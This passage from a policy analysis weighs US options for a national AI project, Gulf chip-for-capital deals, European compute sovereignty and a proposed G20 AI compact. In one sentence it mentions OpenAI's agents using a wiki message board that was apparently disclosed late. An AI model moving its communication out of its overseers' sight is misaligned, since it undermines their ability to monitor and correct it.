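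Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the government would begin an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories joining more or less voluntarily and their best researchers moving to secure sites. He argued that no start-up could protect the weights of a superintelligent system from foreign spies or be trusted to command such a system. The security argument is the stronger of the two, given Brundage's view of how easily a state could steal weights today.

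Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national AI project with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme at its height, about $244 billion a year in today's economy, could pay for a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The estimate assumes that the project has enough power and that the country's new chips are pooled in it. The $244 billion is about 0.8% of national output, twice the peak share that the Congressional Research Service gives for Apollo. At the Apollo share given by the Service, the budget would be around $120 billion.

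Even the higher sum is only a third of what the four largest builders planned to spend in 2026. The government would therefore contribute less by spending money than by using its power to combine chips that companies now divide among competing laboratories and millions of customers. Those customers would then get worse service or higher prices. A single huge training run would also be risky, because researchers who test many ideas on smaller models may find one that makes it unnecessary.

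The June export order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a secret project would probably exclude many of the same people. American laboratories employ so many researchers from abroad that strict security could slow the work it was meant to protect. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe.

The president would need Congress to provide the money and probably to make unwilling companies take part. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The Defense Production Act gives presidents more room to direct suppliers. It is unclear whether the Act could force a company to train a model without certain limits, because making a new product against its designers' judgement is different from delivering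 an existing product ahead of other orders.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes a single national project mainly because it would concentrate so much power in the state. Competing companies can refuse an order, as Anthropic did, while a single project would have one chain of command ending with the president. Supporters reply that without such a project, a few unelected executives would hold the same power. That is a good argument for public oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight would survive inside a secret programme. A declared national project could also lead China to speed up its own efforts, with the dangers of a race.

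### Public shares in AI companies

The last proposal would leave companies in charge but give the public part of their value. A Senate bill, S. 4825, would transfer 50% of the shares in leading AI companies to public ownership. OpenAI has reportedly considered a public stake of 5%. Supporters argue that public research and everyone's writing helped create these systems, and that people who may lose work to AI should receive some of the profits.

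Anthropic's share offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, so a government stake of half the company would have been worth $750 billion, more than 100 times Stanford HAI's count of federal AI spending in 2024. A 5% stake would have been worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each person in the country. These are values on paper. If the government tried to sell half of Anthropic, the price would fall, and the company is still losing money, so it has no profits to share yet.

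Norway has turned its oil industry's success into lasting public wealth by taxing oil companies heavily and investing the money abroad in thousands of other companies. This protects the public if oil does badly. A fund full of AI shares would not offer that protection, because it would lose most of its value in an AI crash, when workers and the Treasury might need it most.

Owning shares would also give the government less control than supporters of the idea may expect. Control depends more on voting rights and the power to appoint directors than on the share of profits. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the company and appointed its directors, while Microsoft held about 27% but could not appoint them. A 5% stake with no special rights would have given the government no legal say in either dispute with Anthropic. A 50% voting stake probably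 would have, but it would also give every later administration the same say.

The main objection to public ownership is that the government also regulates these companies, buys from them and decides which of their rivals may have chips. If the government had owned half of Anthropic, the June export order would have cost it money. With such a stake, officials might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model, or favor companies the government owned. After the Intel purchase in August 2025, Trump said he would make deals like it "all day long" and would help companies that made them, which gives competitors without a federal shareholder good reason to worry.

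An independent fund without voting rights would reduce this conflict, but the government would give up control. A compulsory transfer of shares would probably face a challenge under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The result might depend on whether judges considered the transfer a seizure or a tax. Investors could react before the courts rule, since those who expect to lose half their shares will be reluctant to pay for the next data centre.

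### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Speed | Security | Accountability | Concentration of power | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from companies | Fastest at present | Varies by company | Contracts, courts and competition | A few companies | Little new alarm |
| Research and shared computers | Slow | Better testing, little added protection | Open results and independent experts | Spreads expertise | Rivals can use published work |
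| Publicly owned AI | Slow to start | Can be strict, but adds a target | Congress, if it can see the work | Adds a public competitor | Depends on military use |
| Manhattan-style project | Possibly fast after a disruptive start | Potentially the strictest | Weak if secret | Highest, in the executive | Most alarming |
| Public shares | No direct gain | No direct gain | Depends on voting rights | Joins company and state interests | Foreign customers may trust the companies less |

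Only the Manhattan-style project promises both more speed and more security, but it does worst on the other three tests. Its supporters have to show that a lead of some months would be decisive, because little else would justify that much secrecy and concentrated power. Public shareholding is the best way to distribute the profits, but it does little else. A government that wants safer models or better-protected weights can require them by law without owning shares.

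For now, the best choice seems to be for the government to buy AI from several companies and spend much more on public expertise, including a modest public laboratory. This would keep private money in the field and give officials advice from people who aren't selling to them. The plan would need rethinking if one company moved well ahead of the rest, because the government could no longer switch suppliers easily and stronger public control would be much easier to defend.

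None of the five proposals settles who decides about uses that are legal but that the developer considers unsafe, the question that caused the Anthropic dispute. Congress could itself set limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. That would give the Pentagon less reason to fear companies' private rules and companies less reason to write them. Congress could also define when an agency may withdraw a model and how quickly a court must review the decision.

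### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Engineers can investigate whether a supplier could hide sabotage in a new model, and security tests can show how well companies protect their weights. The government could start a small public laboratory to find out cheaply whether one could hire good researchers. The most important factual dispute is whether a short lead would bring lasting dominance. It is also the hardest to settle in advance, so people often support or oppose a Manhattan-style project on the basis of a forecast.

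Other disagreements would remain even with better measurements and a shared forecast. Some people would rather trust an elected president than a company's founders with a dangerous technology. Others fear the state more because it has police and an army, and its citizens can't switch to a competitor. People also disagree about whether the profits belong entirely to the investors who took the risk or partly to the public.

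The argument over "all lawful uses" involves both facts and values. Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, but it has no special authority to decide how many mistakes are acceptable in a war. With surveillance, by contrast, a more reliable model could make the problem worse. Amodei objected partly because the model might collect more than its users intended, but also because AI could make it practical to watch millions of people in ways that existing law still allows.

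## The Gulf oil states: capital and electricity in exchange for chips

The governments of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar invest oil and gas income in American AI companies. They also offer land and electricity to developers who struggle to get enough of either at home. In return they want advanced chips, which they can't buy without American permission. The Baker Institute (2026) argues that the usual story of a race between two countries leaves out the Gulf's large role.

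### How the exchange works

The clearest example is the Emirati deal of May 2025, in which the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would get at home, and Washington agreed to let it buy advanced chips. An Emirati company puts up the buildings in Abu Dhabi and supplies the power, while American companies run much of the computing and sell it to their customers. The UAE's rulers can allot a site and a grid connection without the zoning fights that slow projects in the United States.

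The Gulf states fear that Washington will cut off their supply of AI chips, because it has done so before. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Flagship projects stalled, and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. Trump dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule on the day he landed in Riyadh in May 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), but a later president could reverse that decision just as quickly.

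The Gulf states also want American protection. "AI is the mother of all insurance policies," Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor, meaning that Washington would have more reason to defend countries on which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depended. The 2026 war with Iran was an early setback for this idea, because American data centres themselves became targets.

American officials worry mainly that China could obtain the chips, rent time on them or steal the models that run on them. They also have to consider what the Gulf governments might do with the technology, and whether American companies could come to depend on those governments.

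### G42, MGX and Humain

G42 is the UAE's main AI company. It builds data centres through one subsidiary, Khazna, and sells cloud services through another, Core42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and national security adviser, so the company is closely tied to the state. G42 once worked closely with Chinese technology companies but said in 2023 that it was giving up those ties. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. That year the two companies also announced a $1 billion project in Kenya, which The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* describes as including a data centre and research on local languages. According to DW, a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya fell through in May 2026.

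MGX, which G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, invests abroad and has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sheikh Tahnoon is also its chairman. The shares give Abu Dhabi a claim on future profits and access to executives, but not control of any laboratory or the right to copy a model.

Humain is the Saudi equivalent of both companies. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund set it up in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman, to build data centres, develop Arabic models and invest in other companies. Qatar started later. Its sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and, in December 2025, launched a national AI company, Qai.

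### Announced and working capacity

Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts, starting with 1, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI is to be among its users.

In December 2026, Khazna finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings were not yet in service because Khazna was only beginning to test the equipment. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) adds that the company was preparing to hand over a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

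| Site | Announced capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | About 4% built by December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, its first stage | 1,000 MW | Under construction |
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Finished, in testing |
| Ajman | 100 MW | Nearly ready for handover |
| xAI's data centre in Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | Under construction in spring 2026 |

When Latitude Media reported on the status of the Saudi site, it found that none of the big Gulf projects announced since May 2025 was finished, including a $10 billion partnership between Google and Humain.

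The first 200 megawatts could run very roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. That is enough for a frontier project, but American companies will use much of that capacity. The full campus would need far more electricity than the country has to spare. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus could use as much as a quarter of current Emirati demand. The UAE would have to build new power plants, and its advantage is that it can do so quickly and cheaply.

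### What the war changed

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). On 3 April an Iranian general published a video with satellite images of the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. He threatened to attack it if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

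The attacks have changed the design of the campus. The original plan placed the whole campus on about 10 square miles of desert. In September, people familiar with the project told Reuters that the first stage would go ahead with extra protection, while the rest would probably be spread over several sites (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive military data, rooms inside mountains. G42 said construction was on schedule and that it kept the details under review.

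Building underground costs about twice as much as building above ground, according to a bunker developer in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. The company building a data centre can probably afford that, because chips cost far more than concrete. Outdoor cooling equipment is the harder problem, because a drone that destroys it can shut down a hall full of undamaged chips. Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from one attack, but each site would need its own power supply and defences.

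Gulf governments have kept building data centres. According to a Middle East Institute article, the attacks didn't change the reasons for their AI plans. The governments do still want income from something other than oil, but it is less clear that the American companies they need as tenants have the same reasons to come as before, since those companies can go elsewhere. AGSI suggests that investors will want a regional system for protecting and backing up the data centres before they commit much more.

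### What the chip licences require

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That was near the low end of what a frontier project needs. The companies had to accept security and reporting conditions, and export licences for the UAE limited China's remote access to data centres there.

Most of these conditions no longer apply in the UAE. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets certain buyers import advanced chips without a licence:

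- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general.
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep their status after that, they have to become American companies or apply again.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other buyers in the UAE still need licences, though the department says it will look favourably on applications involving MGX. The rule did not benefit Humain or Qatar. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connects the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran, and the text of the rule includes praise for Emirati help in the war.

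*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) criticizes the rule, arguing that G42 can now buy millions of chips and that it is unclear what the United States got in return. The UAE made no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia. The paper also notes that people close to Trump have profited from Emirati connections. In 2025, for example, MGX used a digital currency from a Trump family company to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. These connections make the decision harder to trust and easier for a later administration to undo, though they don't prove that money influenced the rule, and the war offers another explanation.

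The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented compute partly restored the limits on Chinese access. The July rule's exemptions don't override restrictions on particular uses and users, so the new limits should also apply to G42.

In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026), Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy calls the November rule a major but incomplete step. A Chinese company could still reach the chips through a cloud reseller or another intermediary, possibly without the Gulf partner's knowledge. Chinese contractors could also supply hardware or software that connects to American systems. Data-centre operators therefore need a reliable way to check who owns their customers and whom those customers work with.

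Dent doesn't think diplomatic promises, or making G42 an American company on paper, can settle the doubts about it. Outsiders would have to verify its operations, ownership and partnerships. She sees a similar problem in Saudi Arabia, which wants control of every layer of its AI systems and works with both American and Chinese companies. Most of the leaks she describes are hypothetical, though a well-hidden customer would leave little public evidence.

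Closing these gaps would take more inspectors than the responsible bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has. According to the American Security Project, BIS lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025. The group wants Washington to publish clear security and reporting requirements for Gulf companies. Such rules would also help the Gulf states, because it would be harder for Washington to cut off chip sales to a buyer that had met a published standard.

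### Whether "petro-state competitor" is the right label

None of the Gulf states develops frontier systems of its own, so none is a competitor. Abu Dhabi came closest in 2023, when its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then among the best open-weight models. It has since fallen far behind American and Chinese developers. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The university later made a version on its own base model, which took real skill, but that version is not at the frontier. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to a story linked from Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026).

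The Gulf states resemble landlords. They provide buildings and power for other countries' chips and models, and they own shares in some of their tenants. Marks's *The Landlord Question* describes a more ambitious Saudi idea, an exchange for computing power that would let the kingdom influence prices as OPEC does for oil. The comparison with oil is weak because a data centre, unlike an oil well, needs new American chips every few years to stay valuable. Without them it loses most of its customers, and Saudi Arabia can't make them itself.

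The Gulf states also bargain with both Washington and Beijing. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres and telecoms networks across the region, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). The Saudi oil company Aramco has run DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. The Middle East Institute (2026) argues that the Gulf could pursue its plans without Washington, by a longer and more complicated route involving Beijing.

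That threat is credible for models and cloud services but not for chips. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and China's own developers want every chip Huawei makes. The Gulf governments seem to understand this. The UAE and Qatar joined Israel in deepening AI cooperation with Washington in November 2026, as Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported. But they have kept their Chinese suppliers, and MGX has backed a Paris data centre for the French developer Mistral.

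### The case for frontier data centres in the Gulf

One attraction of the Gulf is how quickly data centers can be built there, which matters more because of grid delays and local opposition in the United States. Carnegie's financial model ranked the UAE first among ten countries unless the war dragged on. Abu Dhabi's construction speed is good but not extraordinary. Khazna finished the first two buildings about 19 months after the project was unveiled, while OpenAI's much larger campus in Texas takes about two years.

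Capital is a weaker reason to build in the Gulf. Gulf funds can pay for a data centre in Texas, as MGX already does, as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. Their money is a reason to welcome Gulf investors but not to move American compute to the Gulf, although those investors may insist on some projects at home.

Supporters also want to keep the region on American technology. An article in Foreign Policy warns that if Washington turns away willing partners, China will quickly supply them instead. Events after the 2023 restrictions give this some support. But selling chips doesn't ensure that customers will use American models, because a Saudi company can run Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek on Nvidia hardware. To keep customers in the Gulf, American developers also have to offer models that are better or cheaper to use than the free Chinese ones.

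### The case against

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, by Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), argues that the United States has more reliable allies to build with and that Beijing can't make the Gulf a better offer. It compares the plan to America's old dependence on the region's oil. The war has since added a danger in the Gulf that few of those allies face.

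The Gulf's potential influence depends on its share of the chips. The region could receive 5–10% of new AI chips over the next decade, according to another Middle East Institute analysis. A government that hosted that many could hurt a single American company by threatening to cut off its electricity, especially if the company had no spare capacity elsewhere. But it could hardly coerce the whole American industry, and Washington could respond by withholding the next generation of chips. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls this relationship "asymmetric interdependence".

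The political risk is harder to offset. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or war. They could do some of this with downloaded Chinese models, but more chips would let them watch far more people. American companies that operate the data centres could refuse such work. However, the July rule lets Emirati agencies import chips without a licence, and an agency that owns its chips needs no one else's consent to use them this way.

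Theft of model weights would be the most serious loss for the United States, because the thief would get the model itself and not just some hours of computing. Leber and colleagues think weights will be harder to protect in the UAE now that Washington has less information and legal authority there. The weights of unreleased models and the research behind them should therefore stay in places that are easier to defend and inspect. It is still reasonable to put a data centre in Abu Dhabi to serve customers in Asia and Africa with models already on sale, if its operator can move the work elsewhere after an attack.

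## The other Western democracies: allies, customers or competitors

Britain, Canada, the EU countries, Japan and South Korea buy American chips and models, much as the Gulf states do. Most of them are also military allies of the United States, and very few have companies that compete with its leading developers. Their governments therefore have to work out how much they can still decide for themselves.

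AI sovereignty is a state's ability to make its own decisions about the AI it builds, buys and relies on. Clancy and Naugle use a stricter definition, the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and propose measuring it by the share of a country's compute and frontier models that is its own. By that measure, a country with one small data centre of its own and no foreign AI would score 100% for compute, while a country that could choose among five foreign suppliers might score close to zero. The share helps estimate what a country would have left in an embargo, but it is a poor measure of how much choice the country has the rest of the time.

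### What a host government can decide

Stanford HAI divides AI sovereignty into five layers: infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another. For example, German hospitals might run an American model on Nvidia chips in a data centre near Frankfurt that an American cloud company operates.

| Layer | What Germany and the EU can decide | What they can't decide |
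|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Whether to permit the building, how to tax it and when to connect it to the grid | Whether Nvidia may sell it the next generation of chips |
| Data | Whether patient records have to stay in Europe | Whether American investigators demand data that the company holds |
| Models | What the developer has to disclose before selling the model in Europe | How the developer trains the model and whether it keeps updating it |
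| Applications | Which hospitals may use the model and for what | Whether the service stays available |
| Talent | University places and work visas | Where the company does its research |

The government can stop or shape the service but has little power to keep it running. Under the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's newest models, a data centre like this one would have kept its chips and electricity but lost the model for 18 days. The hospitals could have switched to an open-weight model if their software allowed it, so making software easy to move between models may be the cheapest way to gain some sovereignty.

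Hosting the data centre still helps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily inspect, tax and bargain with a company that has sunk money into the country than with one that serves it from another continent. But they point out that the host doesn't automatically control the models.

### Why Europe has many AI supercomputers but little compute

The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, compared with 41 in North America and 85 in China, according to Stanford HAI. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

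Both findings can be true because Stanford HAI counts machines regardless of size. If the 44 drew an average of 5 megawatts each, they would use 220 megawatts in total, while New Carlisle had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. The count is also cumulative, so it can include outdated machines. It covers only computers with public backing, while private companies own most of the world's large AI clusters. Google alone has about a quarter of global AI compute, compared with less than 5% for the whole EU.

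European governments have also spread their money widely. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, lists 19 "AI Factories" in 16 countries for €2.6 billion. That is an average of about €137 million each, enough for roughly 4,500 H100 chips at their release price if nothing went to buildings or staff. No site of this size could support a frontier project, though these sites are useful to universities and small companies and give every participating country something to show its voters.

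Private companies could build bigger sites, but they would have to wait for power. New data centres can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in Britain, compared with one to three in the United States as a whole. France has identified four sites next to power stations where it promises an almost immediate connection. A few sites like those could add more computing capacity in Europe than another round of small public machines.

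### Public contracts and Britain's venture fund

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion by Britain, $505 million by Germany and $320 million by France. This total excludes grants, so the closest American figure is the $4.6 billion in contracts and similar agreements that Stanford HAI counted. The comparison still overstates Europe's relative spending, because many of the European figures are maximum contract values, while the American figures are money the government has committed. European spending is growing, and Germany awarded about 40% of its twelve-year total in 2024 alone.

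In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million ($675 million) venture fund, which the Congressional Research Service describes as an attempt to reduce dependence on foreign AI and support British start-ups. The fund equals about two weeks of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. It could help young companies avoid a foreign takeover like Google's purchase of DeepMind, but it can't pay for a British frontier system.

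### The EU's planned gigafactories

The EU's most ambitious project is a set of large computing sites that it calls AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. One of the larger sites would match what OpenAI's Abilene campus was already running in December 2025.

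The advertised budget for the gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €10 billion is supposed to be public money. When the tender opened in July 2026, only about €1 billion from the EU was firm, and member states were supposed to match it. The rest depended on an EU budget that the members had not yet agreed. The public share will be a guarantee to buy computing time, so governments will get access to the gigafactories, but the companies that build them will own and run them.

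In October the EU moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence that companies have lost interest, because bidders often wait until the last days and 76 groups had said in 2025 that they might take part. The next delay is more worrying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives a new deadline of 4 February 2027 for one of the tender's two parts, because some governments had not finished budgeting their share. The other part's deadline stayed at 3 December. The EU had hoped to choose the winners in early 2027 and start building that year.

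Even when finished, the gigafactories would depend on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The programme would make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies but leave it just as exposed to American export controls.

### Mistral, Canada and the Asian democracies

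Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is Europe's leading independent model developer, though its models aren't at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how Mistral has begun to host other developers' models and sell European computing capacity, while relying on Nvidia for hardware and Microsoft for financing and customers. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* reports that in June 2026 Mistral, the French state bank Bpifrance and Abu Dhabi's MGX announced plans for up to 3 gigawatts of data centres across France, with Mistral first in line for the compute. The full 3 gigawatts would use about 5% of France's average power generation. If the partners build the data centres, Mistral will replace some of its dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on Abu Dhabi.

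Canada has leading research institutes and plenty of hydroelectric power, which make it one of the better places for American companies to build. Its developers had released 125 models by 2025, compared with 229 from Britain and 1,618 from the United States, but these counts include many small models.

South Korea manufactures much of the memory that AI chips need, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no large working concentration of AI chips there, or in Australia or Italy. Groups of Korean companies compete for government support to build national models. South Korea says it produced eight notable models in 2025, a good result for a country with so little compute.

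Japan is concentrating on models for robots and factories. Forty-four companies and organisations fund its Noetra project, which plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Japanese manufacturers have decades of data from their own machines, which gives them an advantage over American chatbot companies. China is the stronger competitor in this field, with about 4.5 times as many industrial robots in use as Japan.

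These countries could in theory use the chipmaking products they supply, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, to bargain with Washington. But American export rules also apply to some of that equipment, and cutting off an ally's chip industry would hurt the supplier's own companies. Brookings advises against threatening to do so. Still, their dependence on each other gives both sides a reason for restraint.

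### The argument that democracies form one side

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should build AI together so that authoritarian states don't take the lead. They reason that countries that host compute will influence how people use AI, that authoritarian governments would use it for repression and conquest and would be more likely to cause a disaster, and that democracies can stay ahead if they combine their strengths.

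As the Frankfurt example shows, a host country can forbid some uses of a model, but the developer decides what values to train into it, and the American government can decide who may use it. Hosting gives countries more influence when a large group of them acts together, because a company can easily leave one country but not all of them.

The claim about repression is the most convincing. Dictators have needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and soldiers, who may turn on them. AI could reduce the need for both and make it practical to watch everyone. But an elected government could use the same tools, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance showed. Democracies can resist this through courts, elections and a free press, but only if people use them.

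For accidents, the paper cites Chernobyl and the drying of the Aral Sea, where officials suppressed bad news. OpenAI's apparent delay in disclosing its agents' wiki message board suggests that secrecy is a problem in democracies too. But American journalists, courts and rival companies have a much better chance of exposing such failures than their counterparts in dictatorships. This supports a weaker form of the premise, because exposure often comes after the damage.

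The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, which is one measure of their combined strength. It is much less certain that they will act together. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries, including China, had endorsed in Paris. The United States has also sided with Russia against binding rules on autonomous weapons.

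The main objection to this argument is that American companies and export rules also create dependence. The June order on Claude made no exception for citizens of allied countries. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have put Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, in a lower tier than France. An ally that bought everything from the United States would be safer from China but still exposed to changes in US policy.

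The argument is therefore a good reason for democracies to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones for sensitive work, but not a reason to rely on American suppliers alone.

### A compute coalition, Pax Silica and middle-power cooperation

The compute coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would be a loose network, without a treaty or headquarters. Members would approve one another's data-centre investments faster, accept one another's safety tests and perhaps get easier access to American chips. Canada could offer hydropower, Australia sunlight and Norway the money in its oil fund. American companies would avoid power shortages at home, and customers in countries that require data to stay within their borders could use local compute.

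The plan's weakness is that each member must first fix its own grid and planning rules, which a coalition can't do for them. The plan also depends on a predictable Washington. The paper warns against tariffs on allies and "capricious diplomacy", and suggests negotiating any tiers of chip access with allies instead of imposing them.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, data centres and models, and it had 24 signatories by September 2026. Japan and South Korea joined early. The EU signed in June, after initial opposition from France. Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state, has also signed, so the group is better described as an American supply-chain alliance than as a club of democracies.

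A leaked draft letter shows why some members are uneasy. Reuters reported in August that the State Department's draft said countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had also joined, but the draft didn't name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a project run by Europe and Japan. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department had sent the letter, so it is evidence of what some officials want, not of settled policy. Pax Silica is also unproven. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, which favours the group, warns that it could damage confidence in American leadership if its main projects are never built.

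Middle powers, meaning countries such as Japan, France and Canada that are influential but far weaker than the United States or China, could also cooperate with one another. Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", under which they would keep control of a few important layers of AI technology and depend on others for the rest. They would share large training runs and stocks of chips, and agree to buy from one another for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. These markets are a sensible choice because the buyers care about more than cost. A government may refuse to use a Chinese controller there at any price, and may want a guarantee that Washington can't switch the system off.

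The paper estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but says the most likely sources of public money would provide only tens of billions. Europe's record on the gigafactories suggests that agreeing on who pays and who hosts will be at least as hard as finding the money.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) goes further and argues that such countries could build competitive frontier models by pooling compute, data and researchers. The chips planned for the gigafactories would be enough for an attempt, but only if governments diverted them from the many local users they have promised to serve. Cooperation so far has been on a much smaller scale. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes how computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia jointly serve the Swiss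 model Apertus to users around the world. Amazon's cloud is also one of the hosts, so even this project involves an American company.

### What the Manchester Compact asks

Britain wants an agreement that includes the authoritarian powers. It takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

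- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of the four limits how capable a model may become. Burnham has asked companies to cooperate but hasn't yet required it, and Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and offer its testing to other countries. Britain's testing expertise is its best asset in the talks, since the country has no frontier developer of its own and little compute.

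Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Beijing may doubt that, because Britain works closely with American laboratories and intelligence agencies. But Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI is close to China's wording after the Shenzhen summit, while Trump rejected global regulation that same month.

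Governments could agree to human control without changing anything, and G20 declarations aren't legally binding. Independent checks would be much harder to agree on, because they raise the same worries about company secrets as limits on training do. Incident reporting has the best chance, since Washington and Beijing have already agreed to open a channel for it.
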